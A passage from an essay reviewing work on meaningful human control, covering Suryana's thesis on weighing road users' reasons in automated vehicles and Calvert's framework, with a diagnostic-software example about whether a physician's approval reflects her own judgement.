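*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral thesis by a co-author of the simulator study, also considers the reasons of other road users. Suryana interviewed experts on automated vehicles about ethically unclear everyday situations and studied the case of overtaking a cyclist in detail. Reasons from different levels often applied at once, and their relevance depended on the context. Suryana then designed software that works alongside a car's existing planning system and scores possible paths according to the reasons of the people involved.

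A simplified example shows how scoring differs from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules. Suppose that waiting behind a cyclist satisfies the driver's reasons to degree 0.4 and the cyclist's to degree 0.9, while overtaking satisfies them to degrees 0.9 and 0.2. If both people count equally, waiting averages 0.65 and overtaking 0.55, so the car waits. If the driver is taking someone to hospital, waiting might satisfy her reasons only to degree 0.1, which lowers its average to 0.5, so the car overtakes. Under the two rules, a law against overtaking there would keep the car behind the cyclist even in an emergency. Suryana's own method is more complicated and includes a function for the balance between people. Any method of this type needs weights, and whoever chooses them decides whose reasons count for more.

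Suryana concludes that records of behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking in particular encounters between driver and car, but that we cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone. This is plausible, since two drivers may turn the wheel in the same way although only one understands that she is answerable for what happens. One of the propositions accompanying the thesis is that drivers will go on feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If this is true, the two conditions for meaningful human control conflict, because the better a car tracks its driver's reasons, the safer she will feel and the less she will think of the driving as her own responsibility. George and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's sense of control declined as automation increased.

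*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a method for any autonomous system. An engineer draws a diagram of everyone who can influence the system, with users closest to it, then designers and the people who train the users, and regulators and society at large furthest away. The engineer then asks what each of them knows and can do. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture in such a diagram than tracing, because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system.

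In one of Calvert's examples, software suggests diagnoses, and a physician would have to approve each one before treatment begins. The software would alert her when its confidence was low. Calvert observes that nobody had yet developed a framework specifically for meaningful human control in healthcare, because there is always a clear human controller in charge of such software. But the physician's approval does not show that the treatment tracks her reasons. If she reached the same diagnosis independently, her judgement and the software's were each sufficient for the treatment. If, like the military analysts Wood describes, she approves whatever appears on the screen, only the software's judgement made a difference. A hospital could find out which case is closer to the truth by including some wrong diagnoses in a training exercise and counting how many she rejects.
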